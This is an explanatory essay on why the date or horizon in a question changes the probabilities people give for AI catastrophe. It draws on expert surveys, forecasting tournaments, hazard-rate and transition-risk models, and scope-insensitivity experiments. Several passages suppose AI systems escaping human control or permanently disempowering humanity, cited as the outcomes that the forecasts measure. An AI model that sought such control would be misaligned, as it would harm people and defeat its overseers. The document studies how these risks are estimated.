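# How the time period in the question affects stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

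## Why the date in the question matters

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and people who think the worry is overblown, often estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or cause some other catastrophe on that scale, a figure usually called p(doom). Newspapers quote these estimates, surveys collect them from thousands of researchers, and economists build models around them. But they mean little without a time period. A 10% chance of disaster by 2036 and a 10% chance at some point in the rest of history are very different beliefs. Yet many well-known estimates carry no date, and writers compare them with dated ones as if they all measured the same thing.

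Three figures in circulation in 2026 are harder to compare than they look because their time periods differ. In September, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", in a post that TechSpot reproduced. Hubinger leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% when asked about extinction or a comparable loss of human power, with no date specified.

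Hubinger is more than twice as worried as the others, although his figure is only about twice theirs. His figure covers ten years, and any figure he gave for the whole future would have to be at least as high. The researchers' 5% already covers the whole future and includes outcomes short of extinction. The Metaculus 5% covers extinction from any cause, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points.

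Mixed lists like this are common. In the week of Hubinger's post, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* placed the ten-year figure beside three undated ones: 10–20% from the Nobel-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a scholarly review, also lists undated estimates from eight individuals, ranging from 10–20% to 99.9%, directly under a survey average for the next 100 years.

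People also sometimes repeat an estimate with the wrong date. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives Ord's date as 2120 and his outcome as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.

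### Horizon, cumulative probability and median

The horizon of a question is the period it covers, such as "by 2050", "within the next 100 years" or "ever". Some horizons depend on when the question is answered. "Within the next decade" meant by 2033 to someone answering in 2023, and means by 2036 in Hubinger's post. Read literally, a question without a date covers all of the future, but respondents may not read it that way. Someone who sees the words "future AI advances" may well be picturing the next few decades.

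The answer to any of these questions is a cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the catastrophe has happened by a given date. This probability cannot fall as the date moves later, because any future in which the catastrophe happens by 2050 is also one in which it has happened by 2100. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey of researchers applies this rule in stating that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance for all time.

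The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than the probability of one by 2050, but the two can be equal. A person who answers 5% for both dates is consistent, but implies that the second half of the century adds no risk, or too little to change a rounded estimate. Whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of danger they have in mind.

Studies usually summarize a group's answers with the median, the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean, or average, can be much higher because a minority answer 80% or 90%. When Grace and colleagues asked 655 researchers about the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%, so two accurate news reports could give very different numbers for the same question. The median can also hide the effect of changing the time period. People like round numbers, and where many answer exactly 5%, the median can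 stay at 5% even when a good part of the group raises or lowers its answers.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Studies differ in the outcome as well as the date. The three projects that supply much of the evidence use at least five different outcomes in their questions about AI. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, is the source of the researchers' 5%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought forecasters and specialists together in 2022 to estimate the risk of global disasters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that began in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its May and June 2026 round.

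| Outcome | Horizon | Project |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, with extinction as the example | None | ESPAI |
| Human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None, or the next 100 years | ESPAI |
| Human extinction, or a population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | XPT |
| Death of more than 10% of all people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | XPT, LEAP |
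| An event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | LEAP |

ESPAI's phrase about disempowerment causes the most confusion. AI Impacts chose it to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people remain alive. The group does not know how respondents divide their probability between literal extinction and disempowerment, but it sees some signs, including in respondents' written comments, that the share for literal extinction is low. A headline that reports the survey's 5% as a 5% risk of extinction therefore goes beyond what the researchers claimed. The XPT, by contrast, counts only deaths. Someone who expects AI systems to take permanent control of the world but leave most people alive should give a high answer in ESPAI and a low one in the XPT.

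Even for the same date, stated probabilities can differ widely depending on the outcome in question. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the XPT (generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave a median probability of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100, and 2.13% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then. The gap was larger in LEAP, where the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050, the median was 1% assuming slow AI progress and 5% assuming rapid progress.

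An estimate for the next few years can be higher than one with no end date if the two cover different outcomes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes a chart in which experts give a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The same article later gives Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, with no date. If one person had given both figures for the same outcome, they would be inconsistent, because an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than to happen at all. But the figures come from different people, who probably also mean different things by catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people who speak of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

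Some questions are also conditional on AI progress. Respondents to ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" effects must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios specify how far AI has come by 2030. These conditions raise or lower the answer and also make it depend less on the date. One of the main reasons for a risk to grow with time is that powerful AI may not have arrived by the earlier year, and that reason matters less when respondents must assume its arrival.

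### Two explanations for answers that barely move

If answers hardly change when only the date in the question does, one possible cause is scope insensitivity, the tendency to give nearly the same answer even when a quantity in the question changes greatly. In the best-known experiment, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. People may treat years the same way. A respondent who is asked about extinction from AI by 2050 may imagine a story in which a machine slips out of control and nobody can switch it off, then state its plausibility as a percentage. The story is just as plausible when the question says 2100, so the respondent gives the same percentage. Matheny warned in a 2007 article, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), that people may be poor at grasping very small probabilities "over large time frames".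 Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and a guess like that may not depend on the date. If this explanation is right, the length of the period should make little difference, whether the comparison is between 2030 and 2050 or between 2100 and "ever".

The rival explanation is that respondents think the danger will come early or not at all. In this view, AI systems overtake human abilities within a few decades, and humanity either loses control then or ends up with systems it can trust, so later years add little risk. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at the AI company OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without better alignment. His forecast depends on that event and gives no year. *How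 Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term "step risks" for dangers that come with a one-time change, and "state risks" for those that persist year after year. Someone who has thought carefully about timing and expects the step in the 2030s might answer 10% for 2050, 11% for 2100 and 11% for "ever".

Similar probabilities for "by 2100" and "ever" therefore fit both explanations, and don't by themselves show that anyone is biased. Answers for nearer dates are better evidence. If respondents are reasoning about timing, their probabilities should rise until the date when they expect dangerous AI and level off after it, and people who expect it later should show a later rise. Some people do expect it later. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the research director of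 the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a follow-up study where people sceptical of AI risk this century were still concerned about it over a much longer period. Much of their disagreement with the worried group was about timing. Both explanations could also be partly true, of different people or even of one person, who may have a real view about the 2030s but no sense of the difference between 80 years and 800 years.

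### Whose answers

Three groups recur in the evidence, and there are reasons to expect them to treat dates differently.

The AI researchers are mostly ESPAI's respondents. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those contacted. They know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are not known to be unusually good at forecasting. Only about a tenth said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. The "experts" in the XPT and LEAP are a separate category, and only about 30 specialists answered the XPT's questions on AI.

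Superforecasters earned their name by accurately answering short-range questions, mainly about geopolitics and economics. Such questions have deadlines, so superforecasters might be the group least likely to overlook one. In the XPT, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had months to argue in teams and write out their reasons, whereas a survey respondent may spend 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' accuracy carries over to AI or to dates many decades away.

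Members of the public, who answer opinion polls and also take part in LEAP, can give very different estimates depending on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. A modest effect of the date would be hard to detect among differences that large.

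The following sections test the two explanations against each kind of evidence, starting with how fast a probability should grow as the period gets longer.

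## How a probability should grow as the period lengthens

The only rule that applies to every respondent is that the probability of a catastrophe by a later date can't be lower than the probability by an earlier one. Someone who answers 4% for 2050 could therefore answer 4%, 8% or 60% for 2100 without breaking it. The difference between the two answers is the probability of a catastrophe between those dates, so a person who answers 4% and then 8% is giving a 4% chance to one between 2050 and 2100.

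A probability doesn't have to grow in proportion to the length of the period. If it did, a person who gives a 40% chance over 50 years would have to give a 120% chance over 150. Proportional growth also assumes that every year is about equally dangerous, which isn't true of many familiar risks. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), which applies the statistics of life expectancy to the human species, describes how a person's yearly risk of death rises exponentially with age. A young adult's chance of dying within 40 years is therefore far more than double the chance of dying within 20. A surgical patient's risk is instead concentrated early, with much of it on the day of the operation.

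How fast a probability should grow as the period lengthens depends on what a person believes about the danger from AI. Two simple models cover most of these beliefs.

### Ongoing risk

The first model treats catastrophe as a danger that returns every year at the same strength. It needs only one number, the hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Call it h. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h. To get through T years, humanity has to get through every one of them, and the chance of that is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times. The chance that the catastrophe has happened by then is whatever remains:

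P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the formula gives a probability of 0.5% over 5 years, 2.5% over 25 years, 7.2% over 75 years and 63% over 1,000 years. Counted from 2025, the first three periods end in 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Multiplying the hazard rate by the number of years gives almost the same figures for the shorter periods (0.5%, 2.5% and 7.5%), but 100% for the thousand years. Multiplication overshoots because it keeps adding risk in futures where the catastrophe has already happened. The overshoot starts much earlier for someone who believes the risk is 5% a year. Their probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 should be 23%, 72% and 98%, so going from 25 years to 75 raises their answer by only about a third, while someone who believes the risk is 0.1% a year should nearly triple theirs. If pessimists raise their answers by a smaller factor than optimists do, they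 may be following this arithmetic rather than overlooking the date.

The formula can also be used to calculate the annual risk from a probability over a longer period. If someone gives 5% by 2100 and assumes a constant hazard rate, their answer implies a risk of about 0.07% a year, which gives 1.7% by 2050 and 0.3% by 2030. If the same person answers 5% for all three dates, they either don't believe the hazard rate is constant or haven't thought about the dates.

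If a question has no end date, any constant hazard rate h above zero implies a 100% probability that the catastrophe eventually happens, because (1 − h)^T shrinks towards zero as the years go by. This can take a very long time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and human survival, cites an estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At exactly that rate, the total probability would take about 600,000 years to reach 50%.

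A person who answers less than 100% for "ever" must therefore think that the hazard rate will fall, or at least that it might. Uncertainty about the rate is enough, so someone who gives even odds to a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year and to no hazard at all should answer 50% for "ever".

For natural dangers, a constant rate is a fair approximation. Sandberg reviews the fossil evidence and concludes that a species' risk of extinction stays roughly constant as it ages, although in one group of single-celled sea organisms the risk rose from 0.08 to 0.17 per million years as species aged from 1 million to 40 million years. We have less reason to expect a constant rate from AI, which didn't exist a century ago and is changing every month.

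### Transition risk

The second model covers step risks, which come with a one-time change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these from state risks, which are ongoing, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea but notes that Nick Beckstead had mentioned something similar in 2013. Ord's *The Precipice* calls a step risk a "transition risk".

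The entry illustrates ongoing risk with an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there has been one more year in which it could. With a transition risk, the number of years matters only because it affects whether the transition has happened yet. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows both kinds of risk in a medical example. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of death every day, so the total risk grows the longer they wait for surgery. Surgery concentrates a much larger risk in a single day, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years of life.

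Two numbers describe a transition risk. One is the chance that the dangerous technology has arrived by a given date, written F(T). The other is q, the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe. Multiplying them gives the answer to the survey question:

P(T) = q × F(T)

A hypothetical respondent might think superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrives, and put the chance of its arrival at 5% by 2030, 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 and 90% ever. The probabilities of catastrophe for those periods are then 0.5%, 4%, 8% and 9%.

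Counting from 2025, the period to 2050 is five times as long as the period to 2030, but the probability is eight times as high. Extending the period to 2100 triples its length and doubles the probability. Extending it from 2100 to "ever" adds one percentage point, because only a catastrophe from an arrival after 2100 can raise the total, and the respondent gives such an arrival just a 10% chance. People who answer in round numbers might well say 10% for both 2100 and "ever" without being inconsistent.

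In Sandberg's terms, a transition risk is a single sudden drop in humanity's chance of survival. If the date of the drop is uncertain, the estimated chance of survival falls gradually instead, but by the same total amount. Over a long enough period, the chance of survival is the same whether the dangerous moment comes in 2035 or 2085, provided the date doesn't affect how dangerous it is or how safe the world is afterwards.

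People who expect superintelligence very soon should give answers that rise even less as the period lengthens. Suppose another respondent also puts the danger at 10% if superintelligence arrives, but gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 95% by 2050 and 99% by 2100, with no further chance after that. This person should answer 5% for 2030, 9.5% for 2050, and 9.9% for 2100 or any later date.

### Delays, safer arrivals and dangers that end

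Real beliefs are messier than either formula, and four complications change how fast the answers should rise.

Harm may come well after the technology does. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event with an accumulative one, in which AI does damage gradually until civilization can no longer recover. If catastrophe takes ten years to follow arrival, the probability by 2050 depends on the chance that the technology arrives by 2040. Assuming that the first respondent's chance of arrival rises evenly between the stated dates, a ten-year delay changes the answers from 0.5%, 4%, 8% and 9% to zero, 2.3%, 7.2% and 9%. The answers for nearer dates fall while the answer for "ever" stays the same, so the growth between them becomes steeper. Expecting the technology to arrive early is therefore a weaker reason for giving similar answers across periods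 if one also expects the harm to be slow.

The danger may also depend on when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's model assumes that the chance of a catastrophic launch declines gradually as safety work advances. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* roughly estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, falling by about one percentage point with each year of delay and nearing zero in the early 2070s. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives an example in which the danger falls by 10% of its current value each year, halving about every six and a half years. These numbers are guesses made for the sake of a model, but many people probably believe something similar, and such a belief flattens the later part of the curve. With the one-point-a-year decline and the first respondent's arrival dates, the probability of catastrophe is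 about 2% by 2030, 13% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and stays at 15% from then on. The chance of arrival doubles between 2050 and 2100, but the chance of catastrophe rises by only about a seventh.

Under some beliefs about the decades after AI arrives, the probability grows steadily instead. The transition formula treats arrival as a single event that determines whether a catastrophe happens, but Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of advances and deployments. If each new generation of AI carries its own 2% risk, the total risk is 9.6% after five generations and approaches certainty as the generations continue, just as it does with an ongoing risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss such a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each technological advance is like another round of Russian roulette.

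The growth in probability therefore depends largely on how people think the successful arrival of superintelligence would affect later risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that total risk would probably stop growing, because a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent every later catastrophe, including one caused by a rival AI. But it also describes a world where hardware is so cheap and powerful that anyone can build a superintelligence on a personal computer. In that world AI could pose a very high, ongoing risk, with a new chance of disaster every year. Someone who fears this should give a much higher probability for "ever" than for 2100.

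Finally, an ongoing risk can fade. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, halving in about 70 years. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5% by 2030, 2.2% by 2050 and 5.2% by 2100, and only 9.5% over all time. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mathematics implies that catastrophe is still certain eventually if the hazard rate only halves each time the number of elapsed years doubles. If the rate falls to a quarter with each doubling, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely.

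Researchers dispute whether to expect such a decline. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, which will end if people survive it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace its best-known statement to Carl Sagan and offer an economic reason to believe it. As a society grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it becomes willing to give up more for safety. In their model, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that governments respond to risk as well as possible, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments fall far short of that.

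The table compares the answers that follow from each of these beliefs.

| Belief | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing risk, 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Ongoing risk, 0.1% a year at first, shrinking by 1% a year | 0.5% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Transition risk of 10%, arrival spread over the century | 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| The same, with harm ten years after arrival | 0% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 9% |
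| Transition risk of 10%, early arrival | 5% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Transition risk that falls by a point a year, arrival spread over the century | 2% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can't reliably show which kind of risk a person has in mind. Someone who believes in a constant risk of 0.1% a year and someone who believes in a ten-year delay after arrival would both say 7.2% for 2100, and their answers for 2050 would be close to each other. Their answers would differ widely only for "ever", where the first person should say 100% and the second 9%. Survey researchers can therefore distinguish the two views by including a question with no end date, if respondents take "ever" literally.

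### A test for biased flat answers

A flat answer is evidence of bias only when the respondent's own beliefs about arrival dates imply that it should have grown. To apply this test, a researcher has to ask the same person two kinds of question: how likely the catastrophe is by each date, and how likely the technology is to have arrived by each date. If the danger of arrival doesn't depend on when it happens, q drops out of the comparison:

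P(2100) ÷ P(2050) = F(2100) ÷ F(2050)

So the test doesn't require anyone to know how dangerous AI really is, or even how dangerous the respondent thinks it is.

Two people might both give a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The first gives a 95% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050 and 99% by 2100, so their answer for 2100 should be 5.2%, which rounds to 5%. The second gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so their answer for 2100 should have doubled to 10%.

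The second person might still have a good reason to give the same probability for both dates, if they think a late arrival would be much safer than an early one. If they round to whole percentages, their true beliefs could be as far apart as 4.5% for 2050 and just under 5.5% for 2100. Arrival before 2050 would then carry a risk of about 11% (4.5 divided by 40), and arrival between 2050 and 2100 a risk of at most 2.5% (one point divided by 40). So the person has to believe that a late arrival is at least four and a half times safer. Some people believe something like this, and the one-point-a-year decline would be more than enough. But a respondent who gives the same probability for both dates without such a belief has contradicted their own forecast of when the technology will come.

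Giving the same probability for two near dates is more suspicious than giving the same probability for 2100 and "ever". The same answer for 2030 and 2050 makes sense only if the technology almost certainly arrives by 2030, almost certainly doesn't arrive in the following twenty years, or poses little danger if it does. Very low answers can reasonably stay the same. Someone who thinks AI poses no danger can coherently answer 0% for every date, and someone who thinks the technology would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived might estimate 0.4% by 2030 and 0.8% by 2050 but write "less than 1%" both times.

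If only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, then a catastrophe by 2030 can't be more likely than superintelligence by 2030. Someone who is asked about both and gives 10% to catastrophe and 5% to superintelligence has probably judged how frightening the story is and ignored the date, unless they think less capable AI could also cause one.

A failed test shows that two of a person's answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Some respondents may have thought hard about catastrophe and guessed at the arrival date. Probabilities that rise with longer periods don't prove careful thought either. Someone who sees three dates in a row on a form may make each answer a little higher than the last because that seems to be expected.

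### Why a group's medians are not one person's curve

Most studies publish a median for each date, and readers naturally connect the medians into a curve and ask whether it rises sensibly. That curve may not belong to anyone. Here are three invented forecasters:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Chloe | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 12% |

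The medians rise steadily, but each comes from a different person: Chloe for 2030, Ana for 2050 and Ben for 2100. Ana gives the same probability for every date, Chloe sees no added danger after 2050, and Ben puts most of the danger after 2050. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that the group expects danger to build up over the century. If Ana is insensitive to the date, a reader who sees only the medians can't tell.

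Medians can also hide growth, even when few people give the same round number. Suppose five people answer 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% for 2050 and, in the same order, 2%, 4%, 5%, 25% and 50% for 2100. Four of them have raised their estimates by a factor of at least two and a half, and the mean rises from 7.3% to 17.2%. The median stays at 5% because the one person whose answer didn't change is in the middle both times.

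Researchers in other fields have run into the same problem. Epidemic modellers often simulate many possible outbreaks and then plot the median number of infections for each day. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020) shows that this curve systematically understates the peaks, because the outbreaks peak on different days. The curve also can't be expected to look like any real outbreak. In the psychology of learning, *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by Estes that an average curve can come from an infinite variety of individual ones. If people each discover a rule suddenly, but at different times, the average will show gradual learning. Similarly, if several forecasters each expected one sudden transition, but in different decades, their average forecast would look smooth.

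Using the mean instead of the median doesn't solve the problem. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory in the body's balance system, confirmed that when individuals forget at constant but different rates, the group's curve can fit the individuals poorly. The same happens with hazard rates. If one person believes in a constant hazard rate of 0.01% a year and another in a constant 1% a year, the average of their probabilities implies a hazard rate of about 0.48% a year for the first 25 years but only about 0.05% a year between years 75 and 1,000. A reader would wrongly conclude that the two people expect the danger to fade.

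Group figures are less likely to mislead when people agree about timing and disagree only about how dangerous AI is. Everyone's probability then rises by the same factor between two dates, so the median rises by that factor too. AI forecasters disagree about timing, so it is better to calculate how much each person's probability grows between the two dates and then summarize the group. This requires individual answers from people who each answered for both dates. If different people answer for each date, the median can be lower for the later date even if no respondent would give a lower probability for a longer period.

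## Experiments on how people judge quantities and periods

Psychologists and economists were documenting answers that barely changed with the quantity in the question long before anyone surveyed researchers about AI. In most of their experiments, people stated a sum of money, and the researchers varied the number of birds, lakes or lives. In a few, people stated a probability and the researchers varied the length of a period, which is much closer to asking about an AI catastrophe by 2050 or by 2100.

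### Offers to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the claim for damages to include the value that people place on wildlife and coasts they will never visit. This value has no market price, so economists estimate it by asking people in a survey what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. Exxon hired researchers at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the results.

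The team recruited shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta, and 1,205 of them filled in a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl. They read that birds die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent these deaths but make oil products, and most other goods, more expensive. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets. Each shopper received at random one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds that die (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000).

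| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Answers in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this test easily, and later wrote that the result came as a surprise.

Individual offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise. The $8 difference between the smallest and largest versions has a margin of error of about $29, so shoppers as a whole might value the largest number of birds at up to $37 more than the smallest. Even that would be an increase of less than 50% for 100 times as many birds.

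A companion experiment with 1,607 shoppers compared a plan to limit the damage from small oil spills with a plan that covered both small and large ones. When people could name any amount, they offered more on average for the smaller plan. The form of the question affected answers far more than the size of the plan did. When people could name any amount, 3% named $1,000 or more, but 34% said yes when asked if they would pay $1,000.

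The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had argued since the mid-1980s that surveys of this kind would produce answers that barely changed with the quantity. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade explain the bird result by suggesting that the questionnaire brings a picture to mind, perhaps of an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers that can't escape, and that people's feelings about this picture largely determine how much they offer to pay. The picture contains one bird whether 2,000 die or 200,000, so the number has little influence unless something draws attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues call this "extension neglect".

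They cite similar results. British respondents offered only 29% more for a road-safety program that would prevent three times as many injuries, and a laboratory study found that a tenfold change in the number of lives saved had no effect. In an unpublished study of chemicals in drinking water, the risk increased by a factor of 600, but offers only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

### The economists' reply

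Many economists accepted the bird result but denied that it revealed a general law of human judgment. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, conceded that a survey can produce answers that barely change with the quantity, but argued that good design usually prevents this. Critics of contingent valuation had claimed that hardly anyone except Kahneman and researchers paid by Exxon had tested it. Carson counted more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and found considerable evidence that people will pay more for larger amounts.

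The bird study had weaknesses that could have made people's offers less sensitive to the number of birds. Shoppers, many of them young, filled in the form by themselves in a mall. The questionnaire also described the numbers of deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route, so someone who paid attention to the shares had little reason to see a hundredfold difference. The study's appendix also gives results without the most extreme offers, and a line Carson fitted to them rises from about $47 for saving a negligible share of the birds to about $64 for saving 2%. But even these trimmed offers don't rise at every step, and Carson thought the study should count in favour of insensitivity if one accepts a quick mall survey as evidence at all.

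Very large offers also distorted a later experiment, in which Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest offers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which rise in the right order. In the original example, Kahneman reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small part of the province. But Carson read the amounts off the published graph and found a difference of about 50%, with no statistical test.

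Kahneman and colleagues offered another explanation for some of the evidence that people respond to quantity. In a study of pollution near Los Angeles, people offered more to restore two fish species (white croaker and kelp bass) and two bird species (peregrine falcon and bald eagle) than to restore the fish alone. People who ignored the number of species might still have offered more to help eagles.

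Much of the dispute is about how large a response should be. Economic theory, as Carson stresses, predicts that people won't offer less for more of something they want, but it doesn't specify how much more they should offer. A household might care a great deal about saving the first few thousand birds and much less about the rest. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration nevertheless advised treating a survey as unreliable if its answers showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage. Economists were still arguing about what counted as inadequate two decades later. Desvousges and two coauthors proposed criteria in 2012, and *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) disputed them. An OECD review of the method records that, also in 2012, the economist Jerry Hausman still listed insensitivity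 to scope among the method's three main problems, and that several other economists published replies.

Probabilities of an AI catastrophe raise the same difficulty, but a person's own forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive can serve as a standard for judging them. There is no comparable standard for how much a household should care about the 20,000th bird.

### When the quantity is a length of time

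People also neglect time when they look back on an experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which participants watched unpleasant films, held a hand in cold water or listened to loud noise, and reported their discomfort from moment to moment. When participants later judged the whole experience, their ratings depended on how bad a typical moment had been and very little on how long the experience lasted. Adding milder pain at the end could make people judge the whole episode less unpleasant, although it contained more pain. A forecaster who gave a lower probability of catastrophe by 2100 than by 2050 would be making a similar mistake.

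Forecasting is a different task from remembering pain, but forecasters might also neglect time. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues suggest that people asked for a probability often judge a tendency instead. For example, they decide that a regime is aggressive and turn that impression into a percentage. The regime seems just as aggressive whether the question covers five years or 25, so later percentages stay anchored to the first. People could turn an impression that AI is dangerous into a percentage in the same way.

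Earlier research had found that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up. Tetlock and colleagues call this result well replicated and trace it to work by Baruch Fischhoff and others. They illustrate the error with a constant 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63% over a century. Someone who averages the yearly risks will say 1% whether the period is a decade, a century or a millennium.

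### The fall of Assad within three or six months

The test most similar to a question about AI comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a question about the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, in early 2012. Soldiers were deserting in large numbers and the fighting had reached the capital, but the regime still had well-armed supporters and powerful regional allies. A person could weigh these arguments, find them evenly balanced and answer 50% without considering the time period in the question.

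Kahneman predicted that most forecasters would do roughly that. The project asked one randomly selected group how likely the regime was to fall within three months and another how likely it was to fall within six. It did this separately for regular forecasters and superforecasters. The last column of the table shows what the six-month answer would be for each type of forecaster if the risk continued at the same rate after the first three months.

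| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

A forecaster could reasonably have assumed that the risk would fall over time, perhaps because the rebels would either win that spring or lose their chance. But the regular forecasters' figures require an extreme version of this belief. If the regime had a 60% chance of lasting three months and a 59% chance of lasting six, then its risk of falling dropped from 40% in the first three months to less than 2% in the next three, if it survived the first three, just as the first question's deadline passed. The superforecasters' figures imply a smaller decline, from 15% to about 11%, which is easy to defend.

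If the superforecasters are a good guide, the regular forecasters probably erred more on the short period than on the long one. Their answer was 25 percentage points higher than the superforecasters' for three months and 17 points higher for six. People who ignore a deadline may give something like their overall impression of how likely the event is, which will be too high for a near date. Similarly, someone who ignores the date in a question about AI catastrophe by 2030 might give a figure that better reflects how likely they think a catastrophe is this century.

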